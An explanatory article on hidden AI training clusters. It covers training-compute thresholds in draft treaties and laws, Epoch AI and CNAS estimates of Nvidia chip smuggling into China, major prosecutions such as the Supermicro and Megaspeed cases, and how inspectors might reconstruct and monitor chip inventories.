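# Hidden AI training clusters built from gaming, older or smuggled GPUs

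## What would a hidden AI cluster need to do, and what would it be hidden from?

A hidden AI cluster is a group of computer chips that its owner uses together for AI work without reporting them to the authorities who track such chips. The term is used in the debate about international agreements that would cap the size of AI training. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. A large language model has billions of parameters, and adjusting them takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers do most of it on accelerators, chips built for AI work in data centers, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. Governments can count accelerators because they are expensive, few factories can make them, and a large training run needs hundreds or thousands at once.

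A count of AI chips is useful only if it misses few of them, because a state or group that gathered enough unreported chips could train models that everyone else had agreed not to train. How many chips it would need depends on the size of the training run.

### How to count a training run

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as the addition or multiplication of two numbers. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip is its FLOP per second. Four quantities fix the total:

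total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the maximum speed the manufacturer states for the chip. Utilisation is the share of that speed that goes into useful training work. The rest is lost while chips are broken or waiting for data or for one another.

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 9.89 × 10^14. At 40% utilisation, a reasonable value for a large and well-run cluster, 1,000 H100s running for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) would perform 1,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6, or roughly 10^24 FLOP. Five hundred H100s would take 60 days to do the same amount of computation, as would 1,000 chips of half the speed.

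Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, attributes about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018 to longer runs. A violator with few chips could also train for longer, but in that time more hardware would fail, rivals' methods would improve, and insiders would have more chances to talk.

### Why memory and links matter as much as speed

The "utilisation" term in the formula depends on two hardware requirements. One is accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to each chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. A common training recipe keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every parameter: the parameter itself, the latest correction to it, and running averages that steady the training process. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,120 gigabytes, which fills 14 H100s before any training text is loaded. Its owner has to split the model across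 chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results.

They do so over the interconnect, the links between chips inside a server, between servers or between sites. Large runs put a second load on these links because groups of chips work on different portions of the data and, in ordinary training, must all average their corrections after each of many thousands of steps. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one set of corrections at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes. The links inside an Nvidia server can move that in under a second. A single one-way transfer takes 45 seconds at 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than an ordinary internet connection outside a data center, and almost 19 minutes at one gigabit per second. Unless the training method changes, the chips do nothing useful during the transfer.

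Frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, put their chips in one place and spend heavily on the network between them. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of late 2025 could repeat the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 more than twenty times a month. A single large site is efficient but conspicuous. A developer who wants to stay hidden could instead scatter the chips and use low-communication training, in which groups of chips train separately and only occasionally exchange compressed updates, but this is less efficient.

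### Two meanings of "H100-equivalent"

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one equivalent is the computing speed of one H100. Two of the main sources on this subject do this conversion differently.

The difference is in the number format. Computers can store a number in 8 bits, 16 bits or more. Epoch AI explains that longer formats are more precise but need more storage and computing, and that AI developers have been moving towards shorter ones. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 accelerators counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The other convention comes from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a halt to the development of AI beyond human ability. *An International Agreement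 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the unit as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

The two methods give the same answer for many chips, including the A100, because these chips, like the H100, run 8-bit arithmetic at twice their 16-bit speed. In its list of smuggling cases, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 400 A100s as 126 H100-equivalents, and a 16-bit comparison yields the same figure. The methods give different answers for chips with a different ratio. Nvidia's V100 of 2017, for example, has fast circuits for 16-bit arithmetic but none for 8-bit, so an 8-bit count makes it look weaker than it is for 16-bit training.

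Converting H100-equivalents back into FLOP can introduce a larger error, because the result depends on the arithmetic precision assumed. A thousand H100-equivalents running for 30 days at 40% utilisation yield about 10^24 FLOP at 16-bit speed and about 2 × 10^24 at 8-bit speed. This factor of two slips in easily, as the MIRI draft shows. Scher and colleagues say there that sixteen H100s would need around a week for a run of 10^22 FLOP. That is right if the chips work at their full 16-bit peak, which no real cluster manages, or at half of their 8-bit peak. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the run takes 18 days. Violators could not lower their FLOP count under the draft by switching to 8-bit arithmetic, because it counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher.

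Some figures from Epoch use 16-bit rather than 8-bit speed, including Lee's comparison with GPT-4 and those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large AI computing sites, with data hosted by Epoch.

### Where "dangerous scale" might begin

Nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute goes into it, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, while anyone with access to the records can add up the operations used. They therefore use compute as a proxy, and describe the numbers they chose as best guesses.

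The draft agreement sets three thresholds for training compute. It would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the scale of strong mid-2025 models such as V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 3 × 10^24. The limit is set there to leave a margin for better algorithms, which keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. For further training of existing models, often called fine-tuning or post-training, the limit is 10^23, because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025 and many of their developers had put the parameters online for anyone to download. An agreement cannot recall those models, though it might stop people from improving them substantially. New training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The lower figure is large enough that hobbyists should not cross it by accident.

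Existing laws set higher thresholds and are milder, attaching duties to large models without prohibiting any for size alone. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recounts. That was about the level of the most powerful systems in 2024. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reporting at 10^26 FLOP, and SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, would have used the same threshold. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, also uses it. Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP must meet transparency duties, and the largest of these developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. This threshold exempts all but a few companies.

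Other treaty proposals set very different caps. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists caps of 10^21 FLOP from Miotti and Wasil, 10^23 from Bilge, 10^24 from Trager and others, and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. This ten-thousand-fold range suggests that little is known about where a cap should be set.

At the other end of the scale, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the largest run for which it had an estimate. Epoch AI warns that this figure rests largely on xAI's often vague public statements, and its list of large models labels several estimates for closed models "speculative". No public estimate of training compute has come to light for the closed frontier models of 2026. Developers often treat the figure as proprietary, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S.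 entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Epoch AI's long-run trend is growth of about five times a year. If that held after Grok 4, the largest run of mid-2026 was somewhere near 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but this is only an extrapolation.

The formula turns all these limits into numbers of chips. The table assumes a run of 100 days, 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What the figure marks | H100s needed for 100 days |
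|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 3 |
| 10^23 | Ban on further training of existing models in the same draft | about 30 |
| 10^24 | Ban on new training runs in the same draft | about 290 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | about 2,900 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | about 29,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4, as estimated by Epoch AI | about 146,000 |

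How hard a cluster would be to hide depends almost entirely on the threshold. About 290 H100s fit into part of an ordinary server hall, while 29,000 would fill a major industrial site. A violator could break the MIRI limit with a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The resulting model might or might not be dangerous, and a violator who wanted to match frontier models would need a far larger cluster.

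### The declared inventory and the chips outside it

An agreement of this kind needs a declared inventory, which is the set of chips that the parties have reported and placed under monitoring. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters above a small size (sixteen H100-equivalents). The register would give the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and the links between them, and each state would update it at least every 90 days. The chips would move into facilities open to inspectors.

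Most of the world's large clusters are in the United States and China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* places about 75% of the AI supercomputer performance in its data in the United States and 15% in China, but notes that customers elsewhere can often use these machines remotely. The big sites would be easy to list, since intelligence agencies probably already know where they are.

The hard part is showing that the list is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a verifier's work into three jobs. Inspectors have to check that declared chips are doing the work their owner reported, that known data centers are doing no undeclared work, and that no one has a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips elsewhere. A hidden cluster is a failure at the third job, and checking the declared chips more carefully can't make up for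 it.

A training run depends on the absolute number of chips available to it, so a stock of old chips can be large enough even when it is a tiny share of the world total. Scher and colleagues reject the idea that time will solve the problem because new chips soon outnumber old ones, and the formula supports them.

Chips could end up outside the inventory in four ways:

- Smugglers divert accelerators from a lawful or declared channel to an undeclared user.
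- Lawful owners, or a government acting with them, hold back part of their stock before the agreement takes effect and never report it.
- Someone assembles consumer GPUs, the graphics cards that manufacturers sell for gaming and workstations, such as Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090.
- Older data-center chips stay in use, or return to use, after their first owners have replaced them. The MIRI draft tries to cover these by treating every retired chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.

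The categories overlap (a smuggled A100 is also an older chip), so adding up separate estimates for each can count the same hardware twice.

### Who is looking, and what they can see

The observers would be inspectors working for the parties, the intelligence services of rival states, customs offices, banks, and whistleblowers inside the project. They could look for the cluster's signature, which is everything about it that an outsider could observe, including its power use, heat, buildings, purchases, sites and staff. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to detect this signature without the suspected state's permission. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment and measure heat, analysts can look for unexplained electricity use, and trade and payment records can show who bought the hardware.

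Wasil and colleagues caution that coarse measurements of energy use may reveal only large violations. Baker and colleagues analyse only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at 40% utilisation would produce about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the MIRI limit on new training. A smaller cluster could therefore break that limit while staying below the scale for which Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods, though this gap does not exist at SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

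No agreement of this kind is in force, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for theirs does not exist. There are therefore no cases of treaty inspectors finding or missing a hidden cluster. The evidence has to come from engineering results on what unusual hardware can do, models of what observers would notice, and American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and have led to indictments and investigative reporting.

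The export-control record is the closest thing to a field test of concealment, though an imperfect one. Epoch AI points out that selling the restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so a buyer there has little to fear from the local police once the chips arrive. Under an agreement that China had joined, that buyer would also have to hide from the Chinese government, and smuggling should be harder. But a government that was itself cheating could put far more resources into concealment than a trader with a shell company, and the record of caught traders would then make hiding look harder than it is.

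## How many smuggled AI chips are there?

The best public estimate, from Epoch AI, is that smugglers had taken AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate compares chips by their 8-bit performance, but using 16-bit performance would give about the same result for the chips that smugglers prefer. The middle figure is roughly a third of all AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's, or about what xAI owned at the time. It excludes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent over the internet, a practice that American rules generally allowed.

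If the true number is at the low end of the interval, most smuggled chips have already been covered by indictments or investigations. At the high end, China has gained more AI computing power from smuggling than from legal imports and its own factories combined.

### Two ways to estimate a hidden trade

Every chip smuggled into China has to leave a lawful channel abroad and then reach a user in the country. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips separately at each of these two stages.

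For the first end, its analysts listed the diversions that indictments and journalists alleged for 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total because some allegations will turn out false or exaggerated and some chips never arrived. They then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, using an assumed detection rate, the share of smuggling that journalists or investigators eventually discover. Nobody has measured this rate. The analysts chose a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80% (a note to the same estimate says 10% to 60%), partly by analogy with detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. They expect chip smuggling to be discovered more often than some other illicit trades, because an investigator who catches a repeat offender also uncovers the earlier shipments.

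The estimated total depends heavily on this guess, as a rough calculation shows. Applying the midpoint of each markdown reduces the 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 150,000. The true total is then about 600,000 if 25% of smuggling is detected, 1.5 million if 10% is, and 190,000 if 80% is. The full simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for every uncertain input, gives a median of 530,000 and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate alone could account for nearly all of that interval's width.

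The second method multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. The model assumes between 38 and 150 sellers for 2024 and between 20 and 200 for 2025, most of them selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger sellers from April to July 2025, when the United States had blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export limits. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips were sold in those months. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so the model assumes that about 82% of the trade goes through sellers a reporter could find. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

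Since both methods estimate the same quantity, Epoch AI averages them, giving more weight to the diversion side because indictments give specific quantities. It averages random draws from the two distributions rather than their medians. Both distributions have a long tail of very high values, which pulls the combined median up, so 660,000 is closer to the higher result despite the weighting. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is fully justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. But the methods share some evidence. Five of the smugglers appear in both lists, and the Financial Times often found servers from Supermicro, the company at the center of the largest indictment, on sale in China. The real uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

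### How the other estimates compare

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its model combines small purchases through shell companies with large ones through cloud providers that serve as fronts. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the estimate to 2025. The table shows the medians from Epoch AI's comparison. The last row differs from the sum of the two above it because medians of uncertain quantities do not add up exactly.

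| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents (8-bit), 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents (8-bit), 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents (8-bit), both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates differ more in the chips' computing power than in their number. Epoch AI assumes fewer A100s in 2024. For 2025, it assumes about half the chips were B200s and B300s, newer Blackwell chips from Nvidia that each have more than twice the computing power of an H100.

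This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers and their volumes largely from the same source. As a more independent check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

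### What the largest cases establish

Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, so the total depends more on whether those two allegations are true than on all the others combined.

Supermicro, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men connected with it: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, a contractor. According to the Associated Press's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), the indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers at the direction of Liaw and Chang, and that at least $510 million of them went on to China. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which says the alleged conduct broke its rules.

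News reports often confuse the two sums. The larger is the value of the orders, and the smaller is the value of the servers that prosecutors explicitly place in China in the indictment, all from a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Epoch AI interprets other passages as claiming that at least half of the servers reached China, because prosecutors say the buyer had no room for so many and passed most of them on.

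Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He has therefore admitted that there was a scheme, but his plea does not establish how large it was. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Only press reports identify the final buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* names the technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving the servers.

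In August 2025, Supermicro's own compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that the staff saw dummies and that the real machines had already gone to China, EconoTimes reports. At the usual eight accelerators per server, that would be about 17,000 accelerators. Treaty inspectors who count machines without checking that they work may learn very little.

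The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centers in Malaysia, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but when Nvidia inspected the company's sites, it catalogued equipment equal to about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000, mostly Blackwell chips, as 111,000 H100-equivalents. The missing chips may be in China, but they may also be in storage, in transit or at another site, so Epoch AI's simulation varies the number that reached China from zero to 50,000.

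As of December 2026, no government has announced charges against Megaspeed. In November, the American commerce and justice departments said in a joint statement that the investigation began in 2024 and is now criminal (Department of Justice, 2026). Singapore's police concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang, the company's former chief executive, had committed offences over possibly inaccurate customs declarations. They warned her for giving them inaccurate information and are still investigating the company and six other people, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Malaysia's prime minister has said that there is no evidence of the hardware leaving his country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.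 Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

In late November 2026 Bloomberg traced a system of 72 Blackwell chips to a Shanghai data center linked to Huang. The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte, the system's manufacturer, matched the serial numbers to a shipment it had made to a Malaysian customer. This is good evidence that one restricted system reached China, but it does not explain the missing 50,000. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the site. Washington put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist the same week as Bloomberg's report.

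The remaining cases are smaller. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, describes the American ones.

| Case | Quantity | Standing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported, of which 1,776 H100s probably reached China | Guilty plea | Dennis; Epoch AI |
| Earthmade Computer, California | $300 million of servers | Charged, October 2026 | Dennis |
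| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s exported, 50 H200s stopped | Charged, November 2025 | Dennis |
| Aperia, Singapore | 917 servers sold to two companies | Five people and six companies charged | Tom's Hardware |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 B300 servers allegedly sent to China | Nine people indicted, August 2026 | EconoTimes |

The five main American prosecutions have so far produced guilty pleas and some judgments, and a court excluded key evidence in one of them. The headline figure in the Hao Global case, $160 million, overstates what was smuggled because it includes exports that never succeeded. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 H100s that reached China according to the plea deal.

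C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched public records for evidence of the trade. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, as part of larger contracts between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, it found another 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the flow. The Supermicro indictment supports this, since the 50 shipments are worth only about half a percent of the orders it describes. Public records can prove that the trade exists and identify some of its customers, but they are a poor way to measure its size.

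### From a national total to one cluster

On the assumptions of the earlier table, about 290 H100s are enough to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Even the low end of the smuggling estimate is a thousand times that number, and a violator could get enough chips in a single order. One seller told the New York Times that companies bought 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. A third broker arranged a sale of 2,400 H100s for $120 million to a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. In 100 days those chips could perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times the limit. However, Epoch AI quotes a report that the order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's staff.

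A training run at SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s working together, and only the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases involve alleged diversions on that scale. The indictment places $510 million of servers in China. If those had the same mix of chips as the whole $2.5 billion order, they would amount to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, just enough to reach the threshold. Prosecutors imply, but do not state outright, that the full order went to China. It would come to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, close to what Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025, would have needed on the same assumptions. Both comparisons assume that one buyer received all the servers, which no court has established.

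Most of the other chips seem to have gone to scattered owners who put them to ordinary use. Reporters and researchers have identified mainly companies as buyers, along with some universities. Their purchases include several generations of hardware with different memory and interconnects, which are hard to combine efficiently in one training run. The national total also includes chips that will have broken since they arrived, and Nvidia doesn't service or support diverted systems.

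Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo went further, telling reporters that smuggling on the scale of a data center was "extremely difficult and risky", according to Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The Shanghai discovery counts against it, because the 72-chip system is a complete rack of Nvidia's most demanding equipment and its owner had it installed in a working data center. But the discovery does not show that a large hidden cluster exists. The site's plans allow for up to 800,000 servers, according to e15's *Čipy Nvidia odeslali do Malajsie, skončily ale v Číně*, but the documents that Bloomberg found name one such rack and one other restricted server.

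A government could order the owners to hand over their chips. It would then have to move tens of thousands of machines, compensate or silence many companies, and find enough electricity for the machines. Each step would make the cluster easier to detect, and the owners would know about the seizure.

### Smuggling after China has signed

Because China does not forbid the present trade, much of it happens in the open, and sellers advertise online. Freedom Bunker reports that one Shanghai company pledged its 72-chip rack as security for a $14 million bank loan, and that another listed a Blackwell server when it borrowed from a leasing firm owned by a local government agency. Borrowers who feared the Chinese authorities would be unlikely to put this in loan records. Enforcement is also limited in transit countries. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the country does not enforce other countries'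 unilateral export controls, which is why the defendants there face charges such as fraud and money laundering. If China and the transit countries had all signed an agreement, the same trade would be illegal along the whole route, and Chinese inspectors could search the loan records that foreign journalists had to uncover.

An agreement that let companies use declared chips for ordinary commercial work would also remove most of their reason to buy smuggled ones. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and companies paid that because they could not buy the chips legally. Smuggling grew when the United States banned the H20. Under the agreement, the remaining buyers would be those who wanted to do forbidden training, and if the training limit were 10^24 FLOP, they would need only a few hundred chips.

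Enforcement has also had little funding so far. CNAS calculated that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made more than twice what the responsible American agency spends each year on enforcing export controls. Inspectors with treaty powers and help from intelligence services should find a larger share of smuggled chips than Epoch AI's median of 25%.

They would also need to find it much sooner. The estimate's detection rate counts every case that comes to light, no matter how late. The Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express, and the charges came almost two and a half years later. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but the company imported another $787 million of Nvidia hardware afterwards, according to Bloomberg findings reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). At this speed, investigators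 would arrive long after a 100-day training run had ended. Cooperation has been slow even between friendly governments. Singapore says it has repeatedly asked American authorities since July 2025 for help in getting information from Supermicro, and has received little.

None of this would help if the Chinese government itself wanted to cheat, because it could leave smuggled chips already in the country off its declaration. Other parties would struggle to notice, because they don't know how many smuggled chips it should list. The interval estimated for the end of 2025 is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, about 45 times the 29,000 needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

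## How many chips could be held back before an agreement takes effect?

A state that already owns AI chips can hide some without smuggling, by leaving them out of its declaration. Governments take months or years to negotiate an agreement, so it would have time to move the chips first. *Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the main public estimate of how much China could keep this way, at 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. Even the lower figure, applied to the chips that existed at the end of 2025, is about 22,000 H100-equivalents.

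### How inspectors would rebuild the inventory

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips, so inspectors would have to reconstruct one. For each country the sum is simple:

missing chips = chips made or imported − chips exported − chips destroyed − chips registered

The first two terms come from business records. In Appendix D of their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. Domestic authorities would compare the full records with what owners declare, while foreign inspectors might check only samples. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government programs got their chips through a traceable channel at some point.

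The appendix suggests that governments buy broken chips cheaply and then certify their destruction, so that no one can repair them for use at an unmonitored site.

Inspectors have to see the chips to determine the last term. Serial numbers help because they let inspectors look for particular chips instead of only comparing totals. If the factory shipped a chip in 2024 and no site has registered it, inspectors can go to the last known buyer and ask for it. Gigabyte traced the Shanghai rack this way. Inspectors would still have to test the chips to rule out dummies like those alleged in the Supermicro case.

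Registered chips would then be monitored. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (measured by 16-bit speed, like all sizes in the draft) could mostly stay where they are. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to a manageable number of secure facilities, and international inspectors would accompany the major transfers. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them.

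The appendix sets a deadline for each size of cluster. The last column below adds the time at 40% utilisation.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents, 16-bit) | Deadline for registration | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP at full peak speed | Time at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 29 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | 290 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | 5 years |

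Each deadline falls just before a cluster of that size could finish a prohibited run, even at peak speed. This protection fails if an owner links several small clusters, since ten hidden groups of 90 chips are together as fast as a 900-chip cluster, which inspectors should have found by about Day 10.

Most AI chips sit in a few very large sites, so the first days of this schedule would cover most of the world's computing power. Any chips a cheating state had held back would be among the rest, where inspectors have fewer tools because satellites and power monitoring work mainly for the largest sites. Scher and colleagues rate mandatory reports, supply-chain records and whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors for sites of every size. But a cheating government controls the reports from its own territory, so inspectors would be left with supply-chain records and whistleblowers.

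A state could also empty a warehouse before Day 1, when inspectors would arrive at the big data centers to stop anyone from taking chips out. The appendix therefore asks each state to locate its own clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect, and asks intelligence services to gather information on other states' clusters by then.

### Why a small error leaves so many chips

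If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents (8-bit) in Epoch AI's median estimate were about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, the world stock was about 22 million. The 3% is rounded, so the stock could be anywhere from 19 to 26 million.

The table shows how many chips different errors would leave out of the inventory. It assumes that one owner runs all the missing chips together, again for 100 days at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, and counts each 8-bit H100-equivalent as one H100.

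| Share of stock missed | H100-equivalents missed, out of 22 million | Possible training in 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 220 | 7.5 × 10^23 |
| 0.1% | 22,000 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| 1% | 220,000 | 7.5 × 10^26 |
| 1.4% | 308,000 | about 10^27 |

Even a 99% complete inventory would miss more chips than were needed to train Grok 4. To keep a violator below the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP by counting chips alone, inspectors could miss no more than about one in 75,000. No plausible audit of privately owned equipment is that exact. If the limit were SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could miss about one in 750, but that accuracy would still be hard to achieve.

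A given percentage error in counting chips leaves more of them unaccounted for each year, because the stock is growing. The AI Futures Project's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so an error of 0.1% would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

### The estimate in *Plan A*

The scenario appeared in July 2026, and the post announcing it, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) and place their chips under mutual monitoring. A supplement on covert projects estimates that China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant computing power for itself at the start of the deal (80% interval).

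That range is based on the assumptions that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently, that China runs its diversion competently, and that China begins one year before the deal. A longer head start would presumably yield more chips. Chips also count as hidden as long as the United States lacks "unambiguous evidence" of a violation, so the estimate could include a diversion that American analysts strongly suspect.

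With a world stock of 200 million H100-equivalents, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. A reader of the supplement reported its median as 1.5 million, or 0.75% of that stock, and a reply in the same discussion added that this was before accounting for detection. This probably means that the estimate covers only the diversion itself, not the chance that someone later discovers the cluster. In one branch of the storyline, the hidden project has about 500,000 chips, a third of the reported median, but that number is an assumption made to tell the story.

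The third number, 1.5%, comes from Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A*. According to the post, the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, so China could hide at most 1.5%. Because this is an upper limit, it corresponds better to the top of the supplement's interval than to the middle. The estimate is not independent, because the post's author contributed some text to the scenario.

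The 2029 percentages may be too optimistic for an earlier agreement, and applying them to one signed today would be a mistake. Smuggled chips made up 3% of the stock at the end of 2025, twice the top of the interval, but the same chips would be only 0.3% of the much larger stock in 2029. Even so, fewer chips could be held back under an earlier agreement.

In a follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the forecasters call their modelling of covert projects their current best guess. Many team members had different intuitions while writing the analysis, and they remain substantially uncertain. They think more work could improve it a good deal.

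Some critics think the estimate matters less than it seems, because governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would not want to cheat. One of them put the chance that spies would expose a hidden project at more than 70%, but did not base this on a calculation. The usual reply is that two governments that both fear AI might agree on a lower limit, but each would still gain power over the other by secretly going somewhat beyond it. This seems right about incentives, although a high chance of exposure would reduce the expected gain.

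### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Tracking chips has two advantages over searching directly for hidden data centers. As low-communication training improves, a search for one enormous building is more likely to miss a project spread over many ordinary-looking sites. Chips are also more closely tied to the AI work that the agreement restricts. A thousand accelerators in one place are almost certainly doing AI work, while a building with a large power supply might be an aluminium smelter.

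Only a handful of companies design advanced AI chips, and Astral Codex Ten names three manufacturers that matter for the plan: TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Inspectors at their factories could record each new chip before it leaves and track it to a monitored site.

Future chips might report their own location. Each chip would answer location queries using a secret key stored inside it. Inspectors would not need access to the building, and the owner would reveal only the chip's general position. But anyone who extracted the key could use it to send false answers from somewhere else.

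These methods work best for chips that have not been made yet. For chips sold before tracking began, the surviving record may name only the first buyer, and the chips could have been resold several times since. The 50,000 GPUs missing from Megaspeed's sites remain unexplained even though Nvidia has its own sales records.

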